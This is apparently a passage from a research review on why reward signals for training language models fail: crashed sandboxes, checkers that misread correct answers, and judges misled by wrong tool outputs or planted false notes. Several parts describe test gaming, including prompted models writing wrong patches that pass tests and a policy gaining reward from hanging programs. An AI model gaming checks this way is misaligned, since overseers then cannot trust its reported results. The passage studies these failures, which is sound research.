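Scoring a failure as 0 is simple and common. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a coding agent earns 0 for any attempt without a successfully submitted patch. The evaluation in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) counted an answer as incorrect because one call to a prompted grader failed. Scoring failures as 0 favours whatever is least likely to fail, such as programs that need no network. It is right only if the policy caused the failure, for instance by writing an endless loop.

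*Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write programs and another to write tests, combines retries with a zero reward. Each run has a limit of 10 seconds. If execution fails, the system waits 60 seconds and tries again, up to five times, and then assigns a reward of 0. The paper justifies this by saying that all answers in the group share the same reward, so the advantage is zero. That is true if the sandbox fails for the whole group, but if it fails for only one of the eight answers above, that answer's advantage is −0.77.

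A score of 0.5 is nearly neutral in the example, but not on a hard prompt. If only one of eight answers is correct and a wrong one times out, that score gives the wrong answer an advantage of +0.90. A policy that cannot solve a problem could then gain by writing a program that hangs.

Retrying introduces little bias if the pipeline can recognise which failures came from the sandbox. Yan and colleagues' system retries sandbox failures, generates a new attempt if there is still no verdict, and gives 0 for failed tests and for patches that it cannot apply. *LEGO-RL* (2026), another system for training coding agents, similarly reports a failed setup explicitly instead of turning it into a zero reward. A pipeline that retried every failure would often reward unreliable programs, because a program that works on half its runs would pass at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

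Dropping or replacing failed attempts changes which behaviour the policy learns from. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trains an agent that acts in a simulator by writing Python. If the code cannot be parsed, the system resamples it up to twice, so the policy is not penalised for some of its syntax errors. The system keeps errors that occur while the code runs, because the error messages are genuine feedback. It also replaces failed attempts whose text exceeds a million tokens, up to three per group, and recalculates the advantages. This saves memory but removes failures that the policy may have caused by running too long.

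Answers that reach the length limit can also be either penalised or left out of the update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that penalising them adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

If the judge guesses without the tool, the reward depends on the judge's own accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that judges without tools tend to accept unsupported claims, so a crashed search would probably produce more false acceptances than a crashed test scored as 0.

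### Correct answers that checkers cannot read

A correct answer can receive a reward of 0 even when no program crashes. A rule-based maths checker extracts the final answer from the policy's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. It can fail at any of these steps, for instance by treating "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that one widely used checker had rejected. Two language models re-examined them and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. People reviewed 200 of these and found all but one correct. The most common cause of wrong rejections was a difference in wording when the answer or the reference contained ordinary words, followed by differences in formatting and notation. During reinforcement learning, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of the policy's answers on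 average. The training questions were difficult, so this rate may not apply to easier ones.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the recall of three checkers, meaning the share of correct answers they accepted. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which agreed closely with human judgements. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but average recall was only 86%, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions it was below 60%. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, so a checker that works well early in training may reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

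The 38.5% and the 14% of correct answers that Huang and colleagues' checkers missed have different denominators. Suppose a policy answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the checker rejects 14% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones. It rejects about 31 answers, and about 11 of those (36%) are correct. A checker can therefore miss a modest share of correct answers while a large share of the answers it scores zero are correct.

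In a newer audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error and no one had to label the answers. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify. One accepted 53.8% and the other 79.9%, and they disagreed on half of the answer pairs.

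The causes were often trivial. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the errors in Math-Verify's default configuration, and adding a full stop could turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. Xu, Li and colleagues found language to be the main cause because they used answers from a real model, whereas Xin rewrote answers mechanically. The rates in Xin's audit are therefore useful for comparing checkers, not for estimating how often a policy would receive a wrong reward.

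Xin also separated rejections from crashes. One checker returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent answers and was right every time. On the rest it crashed or failed to parse the answer, so a pipeline that scored these failures as 0 would falsely reject all of them. The same checker also systematically accepted some wrong answers because it tolerated a difference of 0.01%. It rejected answers that were off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more. A policy that answered 12,346 to a counting problem whose solution was 12,345 would receive full reward.

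When a program misreads answers, it can change which one scores higher. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a model explains why a security rule allowed or blocked an action, and a program can compute the correct score exactly. They then made the program randomly misread which of ten factors an explanation cited. When it had a 5% chance of misreading each factor, it scored the worse of two explanations higher 4.3% of the time. This rose to 14.3% when the chance was 15%, and to 30.8% when it was 30%. The tests used a rule-based checker on constructed texts, before any training.

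A language model that grades final answers can avoid many formatting errors but still make other mistakes. The grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, a prompted 20-billion-parameter model, made only three errors on constructed test cases from two mathematics benchmarks, each time by accepting an empty answer.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Test suites can also accept a lot of incorrect code, because they cover only the cases their writers thought of.

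Rajan measured how often a model can write a wrong patch that passes a task's tests. The model was prompted to try this after seeing the task's bug report, some of its tests and part of the reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, and 32.0% when it could not see the reference patch. One successful patch changed the program's behaviour only for the exact file names that appeared in the test.

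An earlier version of the audit gave a rate of 28.6%. Gupta and Joshi repeat a figure of 28.5%, as do Arunkumar and colleagues. Rajan lowered the audit's rate after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted as vulnerable had passed only with the real fix. The newer rates may still be too high, since a patch that behaves differently from the reference is not always wrong. With Sonnet 5.5, 21.8% of tasks showed a difference on an input described in the bug report.

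An attacker can find patches that a test suite wrongly permits, but a policy in training may not look for them, so Rajan also examined successful attempts from datasets used to train coding agents. In one dataset, 873 patches had passed their tests but differed in text from the reference. When Rajan ran them, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The rate was 5.4% in a second dataset and 2.3% in a third, but no person checked the model's verdicts.

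Adding tests is an obvious response, but the new tests can reject correct programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Before that count, the developers had revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details of the reference patch. Without this check, some of the apparent improvement would have come from rejecting correct programs.

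*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows how much the count of false acceptances can depend on the stricter tests. The study examined all 2,821 programs in one training set that the original tests had rewarded and an extended suite had rejected. An early set of rules classified 69% of them as truly wrong, but after three rounds of revision the figure was 48%. The rest included faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and programs that had hit a resource limit.

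Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of the 731 original tasks for engineers to revise. After those repairs, Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

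### A prompted judge with search and code execution

Despite these errors, tools can make a judge much more accurate. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a prompted judge that chooses the better of two answers. It works in three steps:

1. A language model answers questions about each answer to decide which tools would help, for example whether the text contains code.
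2. The system runs the selected tools. One checks facts with a version of SAFE. Another sends code to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write tests and run them in several steps. A third uses the same interpreter with instructions for checking mathematics.
3. A language model reads the question, both answers and the tool results, and states its preference.

If no tool seems useful, the system returns the verdict of a judge without tools. If a tool seems useful for only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random between that judge and the tool-based method.

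Findeis and colleagues built three difficult test sets. For long factual answers, they took pairs of texts by GPT-4o mini and inserted one to three errors by hand into one text in each pair. For code, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For mathematics, they paired correct answers to 116 school problems with wrong answers by GPT-4o. They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 problems. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer. In the detailed prompt, taken from a judge called ArenaHard, the model is told to write its own answer before comparing the two.

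| Test | Model and prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, detailed | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed | 88% | 93% |

The gain from 63% to 81% on factual answers is large, but the detailed prompt alone brought GPT-4o to 78%. Three human annotators averaged 77% when they did not declare a tie.

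Tools helped most clearly on code. Without them, the judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that language models may prefer text that resembles their own, and GPT-4 wrote the wrong programs in these pairs. If a pipeline relied on one of these judges without tools after a crash, it would choose correctly less often on such pairs than if it picked at random.

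In mathematics, tools helped on RewardMATH. But on the 116 school problems, accuracy with tools stayed around 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with tools.

On easy programming problems, tools lowered the judges' accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. Judges based on GPT-4-class models had scored above 97% without them. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code interpreter added noise. A likely reason is that the final judge sees only the interpreter's last conclusion, though the interpreter may write several tests and run them in several steps. If the interpreter writes a faulty test and concludes that a correct program fails, the judge does not see the test or the error message that could reveal the mistake. The judge can receive the same conclusion whether the cause was a bug in the policy's code, a faulty test or a missing library. The researchers did not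 record how often this happened.

Tool access also made some verdicts unreadable to software. Findeis and colleagues separately tested GPT-4o with direct access to search and code execution, without their three-step system. Accuracy did not noticeably improve, and with the detailed prompt the model often did not follow the required output format, so software could not extract a preference. In training, the pipeline would have to score, retry or drop each of these cases, like any other failed call.

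Findeis and colleagues also tested Themis, the trained reward model described by Li and colleagues. It chose the correct answer in 48.0% to 49.5% of cases, no better than guessing. Its code tool needs ready-made unit tests, which the datasets did not include, so Themis called the tool but could not get a useful result. This probably lowered its scores on code and mathematics, but it does not explain the equally poor score on long factual answers. Findeis and colleagues could not rule out mistakes in their own setup.

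## Do judges believe tool outputs that are wrong?

A wrong tool output does no harm if the judge ignores it. The most direct evidence on whether trained reward models do this is one short experiment with Themis. Less direct evidence comes from studies that corrupted the tools of task-solving agents or gave prompted judges false references, incomplete records and misleading notes.

### A reward that follows the observation

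Li and colleagues took questions on which Themis had scored the better answer higher, changed the tool's output, and compared the scores again. For a question about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, they changed the output from "Sunny" to "Raining" and counted the "Sunny" answer, which had been correct, as wrong. They report only a marginal drop in accuracy, which means Themis usually gave the higher score to the answer that matched the altered output.

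"Accuracy" here means preferring the answer that matches the altered observation. A model that still preferred "Sunny" would have been marked wrong, even though that was the real weather in New York that day. The question and the answers stayed the same, so changing the observation alone reversed the ranking in most cases.

Li and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that Themis bases its decisions on its tools. A reward model that called a tool and ignored the result would gain nothing from the call. But relying on tools also carries their errors into the reward. If a weather service returned data for the wrong day, Themis would probably reward the wrong answer as readily as it rewards the right one when the service works.

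The test shows little about how Themis handles implausible observations. Li and colleagues selected cases that Themis had already judged correctly, and a language model is unlikely to have memorized the weather on a particular day. An observation of snow in New York in June, or one that contradicted a well-known fact, would have been a harder test.

### Wrong evidence can be worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, asked whether an agent with a misleading tool would do better with no information from the tool at all. They compared three conditions for task-solving agents. The prompt, the available actions and the limit on steps were the same in each, and only the text returned by the tool differed:

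- With true evidence, a search returns the Wikipedia text that the agent asked for.
- With no evidence, the agent can still search, but it receives no information about the task and has to rely on what it knows.
- With shuffled evidence, a search returns paragraphs from pages other than the one requested.

The task closest to judging is FEVER, in which the agent checks factual claims against Wikipedia. The table also includes HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. Its score, F1, measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. A small additional test on school mathematics used a calculator that returned wrong numbers.

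| Task and model | True tool output | No information | Misleading tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 F1 | 22.3 F1 | 4.7 F1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 F1 | 52.7 F1 | 2.8 F1 |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

On FEVER, a working search tool gained Qwen2.5-7B 17 percentage points, and a misleading one cost it 56. Suppose the tool misleads on a share $p$ of the claims and works on the rest. Searching then beats not searching only if

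$$84.2\,(1-p) + 11.0\,p > 67.1$$

which means that $p$ must stay below about 23%. A judge can therefore be much more accurate with a tool in a clean test and still do worse with it in a training run where the tool often fails.

Many of the runs behind the 11.0% score probably ended without a definite verdict, so the score does not show that the agent believed 89% of the false evidence. Guessing between two or three labels would score at least 33%, and an off-topic paragraph does not support the opposite label. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps when the evidence was shuffled, which suggests that it kept searching for something useful. In a pipeline that rewards only "supported" verdicts, runs without a definite verdict would produce false rejections.

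The calculator test is better evidence of misplaced trust, because each wrong number was a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues shifted whole-number results by about 10%, and the calculator returned the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated a calculation. Qwen2.5-7B solved 52 of 100 problems when the calculator returned nothing, but only 14 when it returned wrong numbers.

Off-topic text is also easier to recognise than most real search errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a search that could return only distractors, which are pages supplied with the question that cover related topics but do not contain the answer. The agent scored 9.5 F1, better than with shuffled paragraphs but less than half its score with no evidence. When the search could return the correct supporting pages, the score with true evidence rose to 54.9, but the score with shuffled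 evidence stayed at 4.8.

### One wrong result among good ones

Agents do much better when only one result is wrong. In another HotpotQA condition, Zhang and colleagues forced the first search to return a distractor page and let later searches work normally. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 F1, compared with 22.3 without evidence and 44.8 with true evidence throughout.

The recovery rate was higher still in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, which started from HotpotQA runs that agents had completed successfully. In 3,175 trials across three models and six kinds of alteration, the researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%. These rates are probably higher than they would be on unselected questions,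 since the agents had already answered every question successfully.

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as mathematical agents on 31 problems, with at most one corrupted tool result per problem. For example, the tool might return only one root of a quadratic equation that has two. The problems were easy enough that both models solved every graded one when the tools worked. With a corrupted result, Haiku 4.5 solved 21 of 29 (72.4%) and Sonnet 5 solved 22 of 27 (81.5%).

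The researchers then changed how the agents checked their work. In one version, software stopped the agent when it first submitted an answer and told it to review its reasoning and tool use. With this forced review, both models solved every graded problem. In two other versions, calling a verifier was optional, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%.

The difference came mainly from how often the agents checked. Let $q$ be the share of trials in which the agent checked the disputed result, $a$ its accuracy in those trials and $b$ its accuracy in the others. Its overall accuracy is then

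$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

With an optional second reviewer, the agents made some kind of check in 68.5% of the corrupted trials. Every checked answer was correct, compared with 35.3% of unchecked answers, so about 80% were correct overall (0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353). When review was compulsory, the agents checked in 90.9% of trials. The agents decided when to check and may have done so when the error was easy to spot, so these results don't prove that more checking would always help.

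Agents also recovered partly because the experiment corrupted only a single tool call, so an agent that repeated the call received the true result. This happened in 11 of the 55 graded trials with compulsory review. An outdated web page is more like Zhang and colleagues' calculator, which repeated its mistakes. A judge that searches again for the prime minister of Cabo Verde may get the same old profile and take the repetition as confirmation.

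Models also differ in how much one bad result harms them. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, corrupting only the first search caused a large share of the damage caused by corrupting every search. GPT-4o mostly withstood one bad result, but its performance collapsed when all of them were bad. A stronger judge may therefore handle occasional search errors but still fail if a site or search index is wrong throughout.

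### Errors that look normal

An agent can recheck a result only if something prompts it to. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of silent failures, gave language models a broken calculator and tested whether they could detect its mistakes without an error message. The models often accepted the wrong results.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared silent and visible failures in longer tasks. Six models worked as agents on 24 tasks, such as managing files or booking travel. Software inserted one of four types of fault into each faulty run. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced an error message. In the fourth type, the tool returned a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number off by 20–60% or a list missing one item.

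The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with a visible failure and in 58.8% of the runs with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the silent error. They detected the three types of visible failure at almost the same rate, although each required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of the result.

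Neither reasoning at length nor being told to check tool results helped models notice failures. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with sibling models that do not. The reasoning models' detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower, though they changed their next action more often. In a separate test on two Claude models, detection of silent failures stayed at about 60% when the models were told to check every tool result.

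The silent errors rarely changed task outcomes, but they could do more harm in a judge. Kraishan measured recovery by the final state of the environment, such as which files existed or which bookings the agent had made. An agent that only reads a wrong value may report it to the user without changing that state. A judge's only output is its report, so the same mistake would directly affect the reward.

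An agent's written comments are also a poor guide to whether it believed an error. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, 54.8% of runs reached the correct answer without stating that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually did not notice evidence that was fluent but wrong. A developer who searched a judge's written reasoning for objections would miss many errors, as well as many cases in which the judge recovered without saying so.

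An agent can sound doubtful and still follow a bad result. Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words when Zhang and colleagues gave it misleading evidence, but runs with more hedging in the first step failed more often.

### When the tool contradicts what the model knows

A model is more likely to reject a wrong tool output if it has other evidence. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images. The agents answered before and after each tool call, and another model labelled each tool output as right or wrong. In 309 cases, the agent's earlier answer was right and the tool output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). The rate may be this low because the agent could still see the image.

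A model's own knowledge gives weaker protection against wrong tool outputs. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that tool evidence helps a model that is unsure of the answer but can also override a correct answer that the model strongly favoured. Most of the harm occurs when the model's own support for the correct answer exceeds the support that the tool can be expected to give.

The model's knowledge also determines what happens after it rejects a bad result. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that ran each query twice and discarded the result if the two replies differed too much. It never let a corrupted result through. When 70% of the observations were corrupted, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 27 percentage points on HotpotQA questions that the model could answer from memory. It made almost no difference on the other questions, because the model didn't know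 the answers. The filter detects only differences between replies, so it would miss a page that is outdated on every request.

These results explain why the weather question was so easy for Themis to get "right", because the model had learned nothing that could conflict with the observation. The Cabo Verde case is harder because a judge whose training data end in 2025 has learned that Correia e Silva is prime minister, and the outdated page also names him, so there is no apparent conflict. If the search returns a current page instead, that page contradicts what the judge learned, and the judge should believe the page. A rule to distrust tools whenever they contradict the model would make the verdict worse in that case.

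Outdated documents can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Shah and colleagues cite, reports this effect in models that were writing answers, not judging them. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

### Judges with wrong references and false assurances

Many judges receive a reference answer along with the answer they score. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) tested whether prompted judges notice when the reference is wrong. The judges scored plans in which an agent listed the tool calls it would make for a request. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four qualities, including the choice of tools and their order. A program computed the correct scores, and the researchers measured how closely each judge matched them. In the corrupted condition, the judge received the reference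 plan for a different request.

The table shows the agreement with the program for plans written by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Judge | Request | Correct reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 90.7% | 95.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 78.9% | 84.6% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 96.6% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.6% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors on any reference, whatever it contains, while QwQ ignores an incoherent one and judges independently. Gemini's scores show that a reference made it less accurate, but it seems to have marked down some good plans without treating the reference as the truth. A judge that relied entirely on an unrelated reference would have rejected nearly every plan, since the plans called different tools, and its agreement would have fallen by much more than six percentage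 points. The match on hard requests may also be less exact than it looks, because Gemini scores 82.2% with a correct reference in the paper's main results.

QwQ's independence from the wrong reference is weak evidence that it judged the plans well. Most of the plans were good, so a judge that gave every plan full marks would agree with the program about 96% of the time on easy requests and 85% on hard ones. QwQ's scores with a wrong reference are close to those figures. It may have rejected the reference and then accepted nearly every plan, in which case its verdicts would be useless for telling good plans from bad ones.

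A correct reference can also keep a judge from catching an error. In one published example, a user asked whether a cloud bill would exceed the budget, and the plan being judged gave a tool a predicted trend that no earlier step had produced. Gemini flagged this when it had no reference. When given the correct plan as a reference, it gave full marks for the order of the calls and wrote that the two tools were independent.

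Shah and colleagues summarise further studies with mixed results. In one, by Lee and colleagues (2026), judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. In another, by Liu and Gao (2026), models that audited code missed more faults after they received false assurances from static analysis software, which examines a program without running it. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably restore their performance. Of these tests, Liu and Gao's is the closest to a judge with a faulty tool, because the false assurances appeared to come from software. Shah and colleagues' own experiment with an incomplete amendment record also suggests that faulty information can mislead a judge.

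### False notes to judges that can check

A judge may have the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied prompted judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an agent had completed a task. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, and the datasets' own automatic checks supplied the correct result.

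The table shows how many correct verdicts the false note overturned across five datasets.

| Judge | Correct verdicts without the note | Overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) |

Brown and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 40%, but it varied widely between datasets. On database tasks, Qwen3-235B changed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note always opposed the truth. Sonnet's low rate may make it look better than it is, since it had produced the work in two of the datasets.

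In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 were there and correctly filled in. It then failed the agent anyway, writing that it would defer to the expert. A panel of three language models classified the overturned verdicts by how the judge went wrong. The panel put 75% of Opus's and 67% of Sonnet's in the same category as this case, where the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. The other two judges more often invented a reason for the change or stopped investigating too early.

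This experiment shows that giving a judge more evidence will not always correct a false statement that it has already read. The rates do not estimate how often a judge would believe a wrong search result, because a note gives a verdict on the whole answer, while a search result usually supplies a fact that the judge must interpret. The judges in this experiment could also find evidence against the note, and a judge with one outdated page may have none.

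Some variations bring the experiment closer to tool use. Sonnet had to mark which kinds of error a failed attempt contained, after a note had claimed that it contained all of them. Sonnet marked 80% of the categories it had previously left blank when the note came from a domain expert, compared with 54% when it came from an automated checker and 38% when it came from an earlier language-model judge. The note had roughly half as much effect in the middle of the record Sonnet was inspecting as it had in the system prompt, which contains the judge's general instructions.

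The wording of the note also changed its effect. When the note was attributed to an automated checker, Sonnet marked 62% of the blank categories if the wording was "definitely" and 22% if it was "possibly". Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged over judges and datasets. Unqualified wording may also make an outdated fact on a web page persuasive, although Brown and colleagues did not test web pages in this way.

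The false notes caused more false rejections than false acceptances. On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure led judges to reverse a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes of success did. The exception was a set of software repairs, where many agents had left passing tests in the record.

The judges had reason to give the note some weight. When Sonnet's original verdict was wrong, a note with the opposite conclusion led it to the correct verdict in 30% of cases. A warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5% (averaged differently from the table). But it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Like the warning about the incomplete record in Shah and colleagues' experiment, it made the judge rely less on the added information, whether that information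 was right or wrong.

### Confidence after a tool call

A tool could also raise a judge's confidence more than its accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. If a search raised a judge's average confidence from 70% to 90% but its accuracy only from 70% to 80%, the search would have made the judge overconfident.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues studied the confidence that task-solving agents state after using tools, and found that its reliability depends on the type of tool. Zhang and colleagues, who cite this work, describe this as a difference between tools that supply evidence and tools that verify. A result for code execution may therefore not apply to web search. The study tested agents rather than judges, and none of the experiments on judges described above compared confidence and accuracy with and without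 a tool on the same answers.

The cases printed by Brown and colleagues suggest that a judge's stated confidence does not reliably indicate when its verdict is wrong. In the database case, the judge's confidence fell from 0.99 in the correct verdict to 0.70 in the wrong one. In another case, an agent had to identify five museum instruments and called an erhu (a two-stringed Chinese fiddle) a "huqin", which is the name of its instrument family. Without the note, the judge accepted the answer with a confidence of 0.82 in two of three runs. With the note, it found the same facts and rejected the answer with a confidence of 0.92.

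If the pipeline converts each verdict to 0 or 1, the judge's confidence has no effect on the reward. It matters if the pipeline uses that confidence as the reward, or repeats the search only when confidence is low. In the second case, the database verdict might get a second check, while the mistake about the erhu, which the judge made with more confidence, would be used in the update without one.

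## Do reward models learn to discount unreliable tools?

Themis usually reversed its ranking when Li and colleagues altered the observation. Following the tool this closely is appropriate if the tool is almost always correct, but not if it often fails. A judge should therefore weight each result by its reliability. Bayes' rule gives the correct weight, and the way developers train a judge determines whether training pushes it to learn that weight.

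### How far a result should move a verdict

Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true before the judge uses the tool. Let $f$ be the share of false claims that the tool refutes, and $t$ the share of true claims that it refutes by mistake. If the tool returns "refuted", the probability that the claim is true becomes

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{refuted}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the judge considers a claim 70% likely to be true, and then a tool refutes it. If the tool refutes 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%, and the judge should reject it. With a weaker tool that refutes 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones, the probability falls only to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%. The claim is still more likely to be true than false, so the judge should accept it.

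The judge should change its verdict only if $t/f$ is smaller than $(1-p)/p$, which is 0.43 in this example. The ratio is 0.11 for the stronger tool and 0.67 for the weaker one. If the judge is 99% sure of a claim, the ratio must be below about 0.01, and a refutation from the stronger tool still leaves the claim 92% likely to be true.

Task-solving agents often give tools more weight than this. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted wrong answers in search results. Without a tool, all 14 models they tested could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. On average, the agents adopted a plausible wrong answer on 56% of the questions they could answer correctly without searching. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because a model can know an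 answer without being sure of it. The agents did take plausibility into account, adopting 68% of the plausible wrong answers across all questions but only 13% of unrelated ones, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

A judge also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two pages refute the claim that the judge considers 70% likely, and each page is as reliable as the stronger tool. If their errors are independent, the judge can square both rates:

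$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1^2}{0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2} \approx 0.03$$

If the second page is a copy of the first, it adds no information, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 21%. A judge that missed the copying would lower it to 3%. With the weaker tool, this mistake can change the verdict. One refutation leaves the claim 61% likely to be true, but counting three copies of the same page as independent lowers that to 41%.

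### When training rewards caution

A trained judge does not need to calculate these probabilities. It could learn to behave roughly as if it did, because its developers reward it for correct verdicts. But such rewards favour discounting only if three conditions hold:

- The tool makes errors during training.
- The labels, which say which verdict is correct, do not come from the same tool.
- Some cue that the judge can see separates bad results from good ones.

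In this invented example, one of them fails. Suppose 70% of claims are true. On 80% of searches, the tool returns a current page and is right 90% of the time. On the other 20%, it returns an outdated page that supports or refutes the claim at random. A trusting judge always follows the tool. A careful judge follows it unless the page has an old date, in which case it accepts the claim and is right 70% of the time. The table shows how often each judge would earn a reward.

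| Training conditions | Trusting judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 82% | 86% |
| The tool never returns an outdated page | 90% | 90% |
| The tool's own results serve as the labels | 100% | 90% |
| The pages have no dates | 82% | 82% |

Caution helps only in the first row. If outdated pages never appear, the two judges behave identically, so training gives neither an advantage. If the tool supplies the labels, training penalises the careful judge for being right. If the pages have no dates, the careful judge cannot identify the outdated ones. Its best option is then to follow the tool, because a claim the tool refutes is only 34% likely to be true.

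The judge can also use its own knowledge as a cue. If it was 90% sure of a claim before an undated page contradicted it, the claim is still 66% likely, so the judge should keep its verdict. An error message is a much clearer cue, and the agents Kraishan tested reacted to visible failures far more often than to silent ones.

Repeated tool errors are hard to learn from, even when all three conditions hold. Group-relative training compares the rewards from several of the judge's runs on the same claim. If every run finds and follows the same outdated page, they all get a reward of 0, so their advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing. At least one run must resist the page for the judge to learn to do so.

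### Themis: few failures to learn from

Li and colleagues trained Themis on 13,604 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. They took some questions from existing datasets and generated others, and GPT-4 wrote the bad answer where only a good one existed. People ran the tools, and the researchers discarded examples with parsing errors in the execution results, as well as those with an invalid format, no relevant tool call or more than three steps.

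This filter makes sense for teaching a model to call tools, but it removes many of the visible failures that Themis could have learned to recover from. Some may have passed the filter, since one of the paper's examples contains a failed Wiki Search call. The filter cannot detect silent failures, such as a well-formed result with the wrong content.

Silent failures were probably rare for some tools. Themis scored 100% on questions about dates and the weather, and the altered weather report showed that it closely follows the tool's output. A judge that follows a tool can score 100% only if the tool's results always match the labels, so either these tools made no mistakes on the test questions or the labels contained the same mistakes. If the training questions were similar, discounting these tools' results would not have helped Themis on them.

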